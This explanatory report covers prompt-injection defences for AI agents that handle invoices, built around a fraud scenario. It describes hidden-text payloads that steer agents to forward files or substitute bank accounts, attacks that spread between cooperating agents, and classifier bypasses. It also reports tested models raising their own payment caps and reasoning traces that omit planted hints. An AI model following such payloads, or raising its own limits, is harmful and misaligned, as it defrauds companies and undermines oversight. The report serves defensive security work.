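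Learning can push the result the other way, because an attacker who finds out why one email failed can write a better one, so p rises with each attempt. This happened in Microsoft's contest, where participants received feedback, and in the searches by Nasr and colleagues. But the defender can learn too. If a mail system blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, the attacker is unlikely to reach 200.

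Safeguards outside the model may also help less as attackers make more attempts. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 was still 57.1% with these safeguards, compared with 78.6% without them.

#### One mailbox and a mass mailing

For the furniture maker, an attack success rate of 0.5% means a single malicious email will probably fail. Two hundred attempts on the same mailbox would be more likely to succeed, but a stranger who sends one clerk 200 unusual invoices is likely to attract attention. The risk is greater if the attempts come from many unrelated criminals over a year, or if one attacker practises elsewhere and sends only the version that worked.

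A criminal who emails many companies may profit even if the risk to each company is small. The fake-invoice campaign in August 2026 involved about a million emails. If 1% of the emails in a campaign that size reached an AI agent that could carry out the payload's instructions, and 0.5% of those attempts succeeded, the sender could expect 50 agents to carry out the instructions (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005).

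Whether the attempts are independent affects the spread of possible results but not this expected number. If all 10,000 agents use the same model with the same settings, a payload that works on one may work on most of them, and one that fails may fail nearly everywhere. The sender can find out which by testing the payload on a private account first. Mass mailing has a disadvantage for the sender, because an email provider that identifies the payload in one customer's mail can block it for everyone else.

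## Limiting what the document reader can do

Some designers assume that a payload will sometimes fool the document reader, the model that processes an outsider's file, so they limit what the reader can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this requirement with current models, so each of their six designs restricts what an agent can do.

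The designs apply least privilege, an old security rule that gives each program only the access its job requires. A program that reads the furniture maker's invoices needs access to only one invoice at a time and has no need to search the mailbox, send email or change a supplier's bank details.

### A reader that returns only fixed fields

In the simplest design, the document reader gets one invoice and no tools. It returns four fields, and ordinary software checks them before any other program uses them. Many model providers can enforce the format as the model writes by ruling out any token that would break it, so a date field can hold only a date.

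| Field | What the software accepts | What a payload can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A supplier listed in the vendor master file | Name a different real supplier |
| Amount | A number | Give a false number |
| Account | An account number in a valid format | Give someone else's valid account |
| Date | A calendar date | Give a false date |

If a payload instructs this reader to forward the company's mail, the reader can't do so because it has no mail tool. It also can't pass the instruction on, because none of its four fields has room for it. Adding a free-text "notes" field would weaken the design, because a second model might later read the notes and follow a payload copied into them.

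Reading each document separately also limits the damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads the whole folder, a single malicious file can make the model send other files to an attacker. In their safer version, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no when asked if the file is an invoice. An attacker can still cause a malicious file to be emailed with the invoices, but could also do that by writing an invoice.

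Fixed fields suit tasks that are the same every time. A clerk who asks the assistant to find a delivery date in one email and send it to a colleague needs a more flexible design.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

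If the clerk asks for a summary of the latest supplier email, the process runs as follows:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 is ready.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as VAR2.
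5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the clerk.

The privileged model handles only the names, so a payload in the email can't make it add a step. The payload can still falsify the summary, as it did in Gibney's experiment.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that passes an outsider's text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

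The design also has a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified two years later. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Injected instructions in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

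### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL to address this gap. CaMeL keeps the two models and labels every piece of data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

The privileged model begins by writing a short program from the user's request alone, before any model has read the document. CaMeL uses a restricted form of the programming language Python. If the clerk asks the assistant to prepare a selected invoice for payment, the program might look like this:

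```
invoice = open_attachment(selected_email)
fields  = ask_reader(invoice, format=InvoiceFields)
draft_payment(fields.supplier, fields.amount, fields.account)
```

CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program line by line. On the second line, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the invoice and returns values in the required format.

The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions. The account number came from an outsider's invoice, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.

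Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a short rule that the company has written for that tool. A policy for email might allow a message only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise require the assistant to ask the user. In the example of Bob's document, the address came from the notes, so the assistant would ask before sending anything.

#### Security and completed tasks

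*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results for CaMeL on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office and banking tasks.

| | o4-mini (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1 of 963 | 0 of 963 |
| Banking tasks completed | 62.5% | 52.8% |
| Office tasks completed | 81.4% | 53.8% |
| Slack tasks completed | 68.6% | 48.6% |
| Travel tasks completed | 74.3% | 1.4% |

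*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an overall completion rate of 67%. The security results are excellent with both models, but the number of completed tasks depends heavily on how well the model writes CaMeL's programs.

Later tests by other researchers found CaMeL just as secure but less able to complete tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) helps explain such results. In its tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7, there were 5,581 runs in which CaMeL resisted an attack but failed the user's task. In 84% of these runs, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. An agent that stops so early may never reach the step an attacker needs, which accounts for part of its low attack success rate.

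Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL reduced task completion much less for the stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if an invoice refers to a credit note that the agent should also fetch, the agent can't add that step after reading the invoice.

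CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a typical task used about 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL as with no defence.

#### When one agent instructs another

Agents protected with CaMeL might still be open to attack when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent. They planted a payload in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants.

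The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator wrote the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which read the whole instruction as a user's request. The messaging agent's plan included an extra email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers solved this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. They tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none succeeded when the agents sent instructions and data separately. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, so these figures measure only the protection that comes from keeping the plan fixed.

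CaMeL doesn't rely on recognising a payload's wording, which is the main weakness that adaptive attacks exploit in classifiers, but its protection still requires correct software. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses trust labels like CaMeL's mathematically. One of the flaws it identified, reported by Peters-Gill and colleagues, is that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted data decided which branch of the program set it.

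### FIDES and later designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels but lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides the text in a variable. The agent can pass the variable to another tool, or ask a quarantined model a question about the text that allows only a fixed set of answers. For example, the agent can ask whether an email contains a meeting request and get back only a yes or no, which can't contain an instruction.

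The agent can also read the text in the variable, but FIDES then marks the agent's whole context as untrusted. From that point, the policies block any tool that requires a trusted context, such as one that makes a payment.

The labels combine by simple rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, the people allowed to read a combined document are those allowed to read every part of it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and David may read a price list, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla:

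{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policies. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with policies on, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | FIDES with policies |
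|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were by design. The user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to schedule a payment, and FIDES is meant to prevent files from directing such actions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a successor built by Microsoft researchers. Prudentia tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. It also lets the agent ask a person to endorse a document as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This would be risky for invoices, because a clerk who endorses a PDF after looking at it also endorses any hidden text in it.

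Another design, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks CaMeL's plan before running it. The software converts the plan into a map of every path it could take, then tests each path against the company's rules. One sample rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model the path that failed so it can try again.

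Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for other products, including its coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. The toolkit supplies the labels, but each company still has to decide which sources to trust and keep its policies up to date. Willison sees this as a weakness of CaMeL too, because security policies are hard to get right even for specialists.

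### One invoice through the design

Suppose a criminal makes two changes to the packaging supplier's EUR 9,000 invoice before it reaches the furniture maker. The criminal adds hidden text instructing the assistant to email other suppliers' invoices to an outside address, and replaces the supplier's printed bank account number, which ends in 4410, with one ending in 7725. The furniture maker uses the three-line CaMeL program shown earlier.

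| Step | Instruction to email files | False account number |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan has no email step | The plan takes an account number from the invoice |
| Reading | The reader has no tools and no field for the instruction | The reader correctly copies 7725 |
| Labelling | Nothing to label | The interpreter marks 7725 as untrusted |
| Tool call | No email call occurs | The result depends on the company's payment policy |

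The design stops the email, however persuasive the payload is. The account number is harder to guard against, because the reader has correctly reported what the invoice says.

If the policy allows payments to accounts taken from invoices, the criminal receives EUR 9,000. CaMeLoT's sample rule would block the payment, but it would also block a payment to 4410 if that number came from the invoice. The label records where a number came from, and true and false numbers can come from the same page. To tell them apart, the company has to compare the invoice with something the sender doesn't control.

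The last part of the program could therefore change to this:

```
order = find_open_order(fields.supplier, fields.amount)
draft_payment(order.supplier_id, order.amount)
```

Now the invoice only helps to find an order the company has already placed. The amount comes from the order, and the payment software looks up the account in the vendor master file. A false supplier name could at worst lead the software to another genuine order, so the software should also check that the goods have arrived and that nobody has paid for them.

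A strict labeling system might still block this payment, because the order was selected using untrusted values from the invoice. The company would then need an explicit exception for its own order and supplier records. That exception is safe only if an attacker can't change the records.

### Payment controls that don't rely on the model

Ordinary accounting controls protect those records and catch false information that a model has read correctly. They also work against business email compromise that carries no payload.

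The payment software sends money only to stored bank accounts. It has no field where the model can enter an account, so an injected instruction can't make the model enter a false account.

When a message gives new bank details for a supplier, an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file before changing anything. A number in the message could belong to the attacker, like the one in the false Gmail warning that Gemini displayed. The stored phone number needs the same protection as the bank details. Otherwise, an attacker could change the phone number first, then submit new bank details and answer the employee's call.

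One person should confirm a change of account and another should release the payment. They should check different evidence, such as the call-back record for the account change and the delivery receipt for the payment.

**Limits by amount.** An attacker can easily evade a cap on each payment by sending several invoices. If the cap is EUR 10,000, five false invoices for EUR 9,000 each would cost the company EUR 45,000. A daily cap of EUR 10,000 per supplier would let through only one of them a day. The company can set a lower cap for a supplier whose bank account has changed recently, until the supplier confirms that the first payment arrived.

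The bank or the payment software has to enforce these limits where the agent can't change them, because most of the models tested with Circle's wallets raised their own cap at least once.

None of these controls stops a genuine supplier from overcharging for a service that has no purchase order.

### What a human approver can catch

When a policy can't determine whether an action is safe, most designs refer the decision to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator agent, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

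The value of this check depends on what the approver sees. If the agent writes its own approval request, the approver relies on the same model that was deceived. A request to "pay the packaging supplier EUR 9,000" could be accurate but leave out the bank account. If the false account is in hidden text, the approver wouldn't see it by opening the PDF either. The approval screen should take the payee, amount and account directly from the payment software, and show the account already stored for that supplier beside them.

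Even an accurate approval screen can omit the earlier steps that make an action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An injected note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

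The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions in situations like this. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
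| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people using the best screen still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Real approvers may well do worse than these volunteers, because an accounts clerk who sees one fraudulent request in a thousand has less reason to be alert than someone who sees that half the requests are unsafe.

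Two people looking at the same uninformative screen are likely to make the same mistake, so a second approver may catch few of the unsafe requests that the first one approves. If each person approves 55% of unsafe requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be much closer to 55%.

#### Habitual approval

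In 2023 Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and evidence from coding agents now supports this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative to these requests. Still, one would expect this decline within sessions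 if people stop reading the requests.

Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents and files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Another problem, found in 31 reports, was that a request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of its agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down for quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that a company should ask for approval rarely, and at points where the approver has a real choice. A clerk might approve a batch of matched invoices without much thought, but should get a separate screen for a new supplier or a changed account.

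An attacker can also exploit the approver's habits. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful person could miss private data hidden in an outgoing email as invisible characters.

### The price in usefulness, and the case for accepting some risk

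Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons make strict designs look less useful than they are. An ordinary agent completes more tasks partly because researchers let it act without human approval, which a cautious company would not do. They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without human approval, assuming the ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because it can skip approval for actions that the policies show to be safe.

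This argument is convincing for companies that actually require approval, but less so for those willing to let an agent act on its own and accept occasional mistakes. Anthropic defends the second approach with results from its auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with a classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Business customers who used auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes, although the more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

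The classifier missed 11% of those dangerous commands and 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. It can still be an improvement if the realistic alternative is a tired person who approves nearly everything, but Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Tallam and Miller suggest matching the controls to the possible harm. An agent could read low-risk data after a basic check, but it would need a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files and stronger approval for emails and bank transfers. They did not test this with CaMeL, but the distinction makes sense for the furniture maker, because a clerk can correct a bad draft before sending it but may be unable to recover money sent to a criminal.

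A company also gives up more usefulness when documents often have to determine what happens next. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo and 44% of the banking tasks as working this way. In many of the banking tasks, an agent has to follow whatever payment instructions a file contains. An accounts department has little reason to work like that, since it can use the same steps for every invoice and send the exceptions to a person.

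## Reconstructing what the model was told

Suppose the packaging supplier complains that the furniture maker hasn't paid its EUR 9,000 invoice. The furniture maker finds that the money went to an account ending in 7725, although the invoice on the clerk's screen shows 4410. An investigator has the supplier's email, the assistant's summary and a log showing that the assistant drafted the payment. These records may not show where 7725 came from, because none contains the full context the model received.

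### Why the email, the summary and the log are not enough

The investigator will probably open the PDF first and see the correct account. But the model received the raw text, which may have contained more than the page shows, and the summary may not reveal this, as in Gibney's August test. Extracting the text again helps only if the investigator uses the same program the assistant used, because programs differ in which hidden text they extract.

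If the assistant searched the mailbox, the model received only the passages the search software ranked most relevant. A log may list the emails but not the passages. The long email in the EchoLeak attack covered many office topics, so a log entry for it would not show which part reached the model. Repeating the search later may return different passages, because new mail can change the ranking.

Software also cuts long inputs to fit the model's limit or to save money. Suppose a supplier corrects an account number early in a long email thread, and a forged message near the end gives a different one. If the software drops the oldest text first, the model may receive the forged message without the correction. An investigator who reads the whole thread may wrongly assume that the model received both.

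An email may link to a web page or shared file that the assistant opens. The owner can change the content afterwards, and a log that stores only the address won't show what the assistant read. Short-lived pages like those Forcepoint described may be gone before anyone investigates.

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones. If an email in January made the assistant save a false account number, the model could use that number for a genuine invoice that arrives by email in March. An investigator could examine the March email thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Part of the CoSnitch attack on Copilot planted material in the assistant's memory.

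The system may have changed since the payment. AI suppliers update models, instructions and filters on their own servers, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak. GPT-5.5 no longer reported the off-page text that had misled GPT-5.4, so a malicious PDF tested after that upgrade could look harmless.

Finally, the same context can produce different answers, even at temperature 0. Servers process several customers' requests together, and changes in the grouping cause small rounding differences that can change an answer. If a payload works in 30% of runs, it will fail in all five of five repeat runs about 17% of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

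### What a model's own explanation is worth

If the investigator asks the assistant why it used account 7725, the assistant generates a likely answer from whatever is in its context now. A language model has no stored record of its earlier calculations to consult, so if the earlier context is gone, the answer is a guess.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A saved copy of those steps is better evidence than a later explanation because it dates from the original request, but it can leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are from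 early 2025 and the hints weren't in business documents, so the percentages don't apply directly to current assistants. But the experiment shows that planted text can affect an answer without appearing in the model's reasoning.

Ye and colleagues' 2026 work on role confusion suggests that a model may misreport where an instruction came from because it misidentified the source. An explanation can also describe the model's steps correctly and still be wrong about the document, as when Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed the inflated total in Li's spreadsheet, also in 2026.

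The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the EU's law on AI, says the law is needed partly because people often can't find out why an AI system took a particular action.

Replaying the request gives better evidence than asking the model. The investigator runs the saved context through the same model version several times, with the payment tool disconnected so that nobody pays the invoice again. The investigator then removes one part of the context and repeats the runs. If 7725 appears in 18 of 20 runs with the hidden line and in none of 20 without it, the line almost certainly caused the error in the replay. Whether it also caused the original error depends on how closely the replay matches the original context, model and settings.

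### What current products record

#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft logs each exchange with Copilot automatically if the customer has auditing enabled. Each entry lists the user, the time, the app, the model's name and version, and identifiers for the files and emails that Copilot opened. For each file or email, the log can also include a flag showing whether Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection in it. A positive flag could lead an investigator straight to the right email, but an injection can go undetected, as when the EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's classifier.

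The log identifies the user's prompt and Copilot's response by number but does not include their text. Administrators can view the text elsewhere in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. For agents that customers build with Copilot Studio, however, Microsoft says only that its tool "attempts to retrieve" the chat text, so a company should test retrieval before it needs the evidence. In an older training page, Microsoft directs investigators to eDiscovery, software for finding stored communications in legal cases, for details of an exchange.

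Even with the prompt and response, an investigator would lack most of the context. Microsoft's list of common log properties has no field for the passages Copilot took from a document or for the developer's instructions. A Copilot flaw reported in August 2025 also left some file access unlogged.

#### Gemini for Workspace

Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* describes a log that records the user, the app, the time, the device and the type of action, such as summarising an email thread. Google lists no field for the prompt, the response or the model version, but notes that the list is incomplete.

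Separate logs record which documents Gemini opened. Google (2024) added an entry to the log for Drive, its file-storage service, for each file Gemini accesses. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a similar entry for email content. An investigator has to match these entries with the Gemini log by user and time, which may be difficult if the clerk made several requests within a minute.

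Gemini Enterprise, a different Google product, can record prompts and responses, but according to the technology news site IT Brief UK, an administrator has to turn this on.

#### Assistants built with OpenTelemetry

A company that builds its own assistant can choose what to record. Developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software does, to find faults. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a call to a model. By default, software that follows these conventions should not record instructions, inputs or outputs. Recording the inputs and results of tool calls is optional too. The conventions are still in development, but the software company TrueFoundry reports that the latest version also leaves content recording off unless a developer turns it on.

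The recommended fields include the model's name, settings such as temperature, and the number of tokens sent to the model. A high token count for a short email would suggest that something extra had reached the model, but wouldn't show what it was. Gibney's payload, for example, almost doubled the length of the email.

Developers who turn on content recording need to check whether their software shortens long messages, since the part cut off could contain the payload. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of requests, but OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a separate upload step that runs for every request.

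| Information | Copilot audit log | Gemini and related Workspace logs | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and files opened | Identifiers, and names where available | Entries in the Gmail and Drive logs | Tool results only if turned on |
| Text of the request and answer | Message numbers; other Purview tools can display the text | No listed field | Only if turned on |
| Full context | No listed field | No listed field | Only if turned on |
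| Model version | Yes | No listed field | Model name recommended |
| Detected injection | Yes or no for each file or email | No listed field | No standard field |

### A sufficient record

A sufficient record lets someone who was not involved rebuild the exact context and trace each part to its source. It includes the original file and its hash, the extracted text, the full context with provenance, the model version and settings, the output, the tool calls and the approvals.

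A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, so comparing the stored invoice's hash with one recorded on arrival shows whether the invoice has changed since then, though not who wrote it. The comparison works only if nobody can replace the original hash, so the company should store it where neither the assistant nor the accounts staff can change it.

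CaMeL uses provenance labels to block actions, but an investigator needs them to find the source of a mistake. Each part of the context should be labeled with its source, such as version 12 of the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, page 1 of an invoice or a saved memory. The labels should also show where the software cut anything. The software has to save the labeled context when it sends the context to the model, because reconstructing it from the mailbox would have the problems described above.

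The record should include the model's temperature setting and, if there is one, the seed, a number that makes the model's random choices easier to repeat. For approvals, it should also include what was on the approver's screen, since a name and a time aren't enough to tell what that person could have noticed.

#### The disputed EUR 9,000 payment

The table applies this record to the disputed payment, assuming that the company's system paid whatever account the model extracted.

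| Item | What the investigator finds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original file and hash | The stored PDF matches the hash from the day it arrived, and the page displays 4410 | Did anyone alter the invoice after it arrived? |
| Extracted text | It contains 4410 and, from white text, 7725 | Could the model have received an account number that the clerk couldn't see? |
| Full context with provenance | 7725 appears only in the part labelled as the invoice | Which source supplied the number? |
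| Model version and settings | The same version is still available | Can the investigator repeat the request under the same conditions? |
| Output | The summary gives the supplier and amount but no account | What did the assistant tell the clerk? |
| Tool calls | The model entered EUR 9,000 and account 7725 | Did the model supply the false account, or did other software add it later? |
| Approvals | A manager approved the payment on a screen without an account number | Who approved it, and could that person have noticed the error? |

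The findings suggest that the hidden text was the cause, and a replay without it could test that explanation. If 7725 had been in a saved memory instead of the invoice, the investigator would look for the earlier document it came from. If the number had been nowhere in the context, the model would probably have made it up or miscopied another number. If the tool call had contained 4410 but the bank had received 7725, the change would have happened after the model made the call, perhaps in the payment software.

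To identify the criminal, the investigator would also need the supplier's login records, because the altered invoice in this case came from the supplier's real email account.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out by default: high storage costs, regulatory requirements, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data.

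Storage should cost the furniture maker little. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month, each with a context of 20,000 tokens, a month's contexts take up about 0.8 gigabytes, or roughly 80 kilobytes each at about four characters per token. An agent needs more storage because the model processes the whole sequence again after every tool call. Ten calls per request would bring the total to about 8 gigabytes if the software saved every copy in full, but storing each part once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of the duplication. Storage costs more for an AI supplier with millions of customers, or for a company whose monitoring service charges by volume.

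Privacy is a more serious objection, because a store of full contexts would bring together customers' details, staff matters and bank accounts from across the company. It could also keep emails that users thought they had deleted. Anyone who broke into the store could read all this without prompt injection. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the ordinary log.

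The company could reduce the risk by keeping full contexts only for requests that lead to a payment, an outgoing message or a change to the vendor master file. For requests that only produce a summary, it might keep just the hashes and sources. But a false summary can persuade a clerk to make a bad payment by hand, and the company would then lack the full context for the request that produced the summary.

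The records also preserve any payload in its original form. If the investigator uses an AI tool to search them, the payload could steer that tool as well.

AI suppliers have their own reasons to withhold contexts. Their instructions and search methods may be trade secrets, and details of their filters could help attackers. As a compromise, the supplier could keep the full context and give the customer a hash of it at the time of the request. In a dispute, the supplier could disclose the context to an independent expert, who would use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it.

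### Financial controls and incident reports

Auditors need evidence that a company's payment controls work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law, requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting. *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot's audit log published on GitHub, applies this requirement to financial analysis and documents produced with AI, and warns that companies without systematic logging will have gaps in their records. But Copilot's log can show only that someone used the assistant with a spreadsheet, not which of its figures the model received.

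An auditor doing routine payment checks will usually care most about approvals and tool calls, which show whether someone confirmed a new bank account and whether the payment matched the approved invoice. The full context matters when those checks fail or when several records contain the same unexplained error.

After a data leak, the model's context helps the company work out whose information it could have exposed. Data-protection law may require the company to report the leak to a regulator or to the people affected. If the company knows only that the assistant had access to a mailbox, it may have to treat everyone mentioned in that mailbox as a possible victim. Its own network records may not narrow the list, because in attacks like ShadowLeak the data leaves from the AI supplier's servers.

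The EU's AI Act imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. A misdirected EUR 9,000 payment is unlikely to qualify.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12* in the Future of Life Institute's online copy. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Only certain biometric systems have a minimum set of details to log, such as the times of each use and the input data that produced a match. The article doesn't explicitly require any system to store the full context given to a language model.

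Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, but only for logs under their control. A customer may therefore have no logs to keep if its supplier holds them.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The duties were postponed partly because the technical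 standards weren't ready. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

Ordinary invoice tools almost certainly fall outside these rules. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, law enforcement and essential services but not invoice processing. The closest entry, under essential services, covers software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, which paying a packaging supplier does not involve. That entry also excludes software for detecting financial fraud, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex shows.

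The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) supports this reading. The compliance company Modulos quotes the draft as calling Annex III "an exhaustive list". Even a tool in one of the eight areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" (European Commission, *Article 6*).

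The classification depends on how a company uses the system. If the furniture maker also had its assistant rank job applicants or decide which individual customers get credit, those uses could be high-risk even though its invoice processing is not.

### Who bears the loss

The furniture maker bears the loss at first. Whether it can recover anything depends on the country, its contracts and the evidence.

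The bank will want to know whether the company authorised the payment. Under EU payment law, banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments, but a bank has carried out a transfer correctly if it used the account number the customer supplied. A manager's approval would therefore help the bank's case, even if the manager never saw the account number. The company would have a better argument if the agent had taken a passcode from the mailbox and used it without permission. The bank might reply that the company was careless to leave the passcode there.

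Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the customer if they don't match. Business customers can opt out of this check for payments they submit in batches. If the bank issued a warning, the record should show whether a person or the agent dismissed it.

The AI supplier could argue that its model correctly copied a number in the file. The company would have to show that the product fell short of what the contract promised, for instance by passing on hidden text the supplier had said it would remove. Many software contracts also cap the supplier's liability and make the customer responsible for checking the output. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals, so they would not help the company recover its money.

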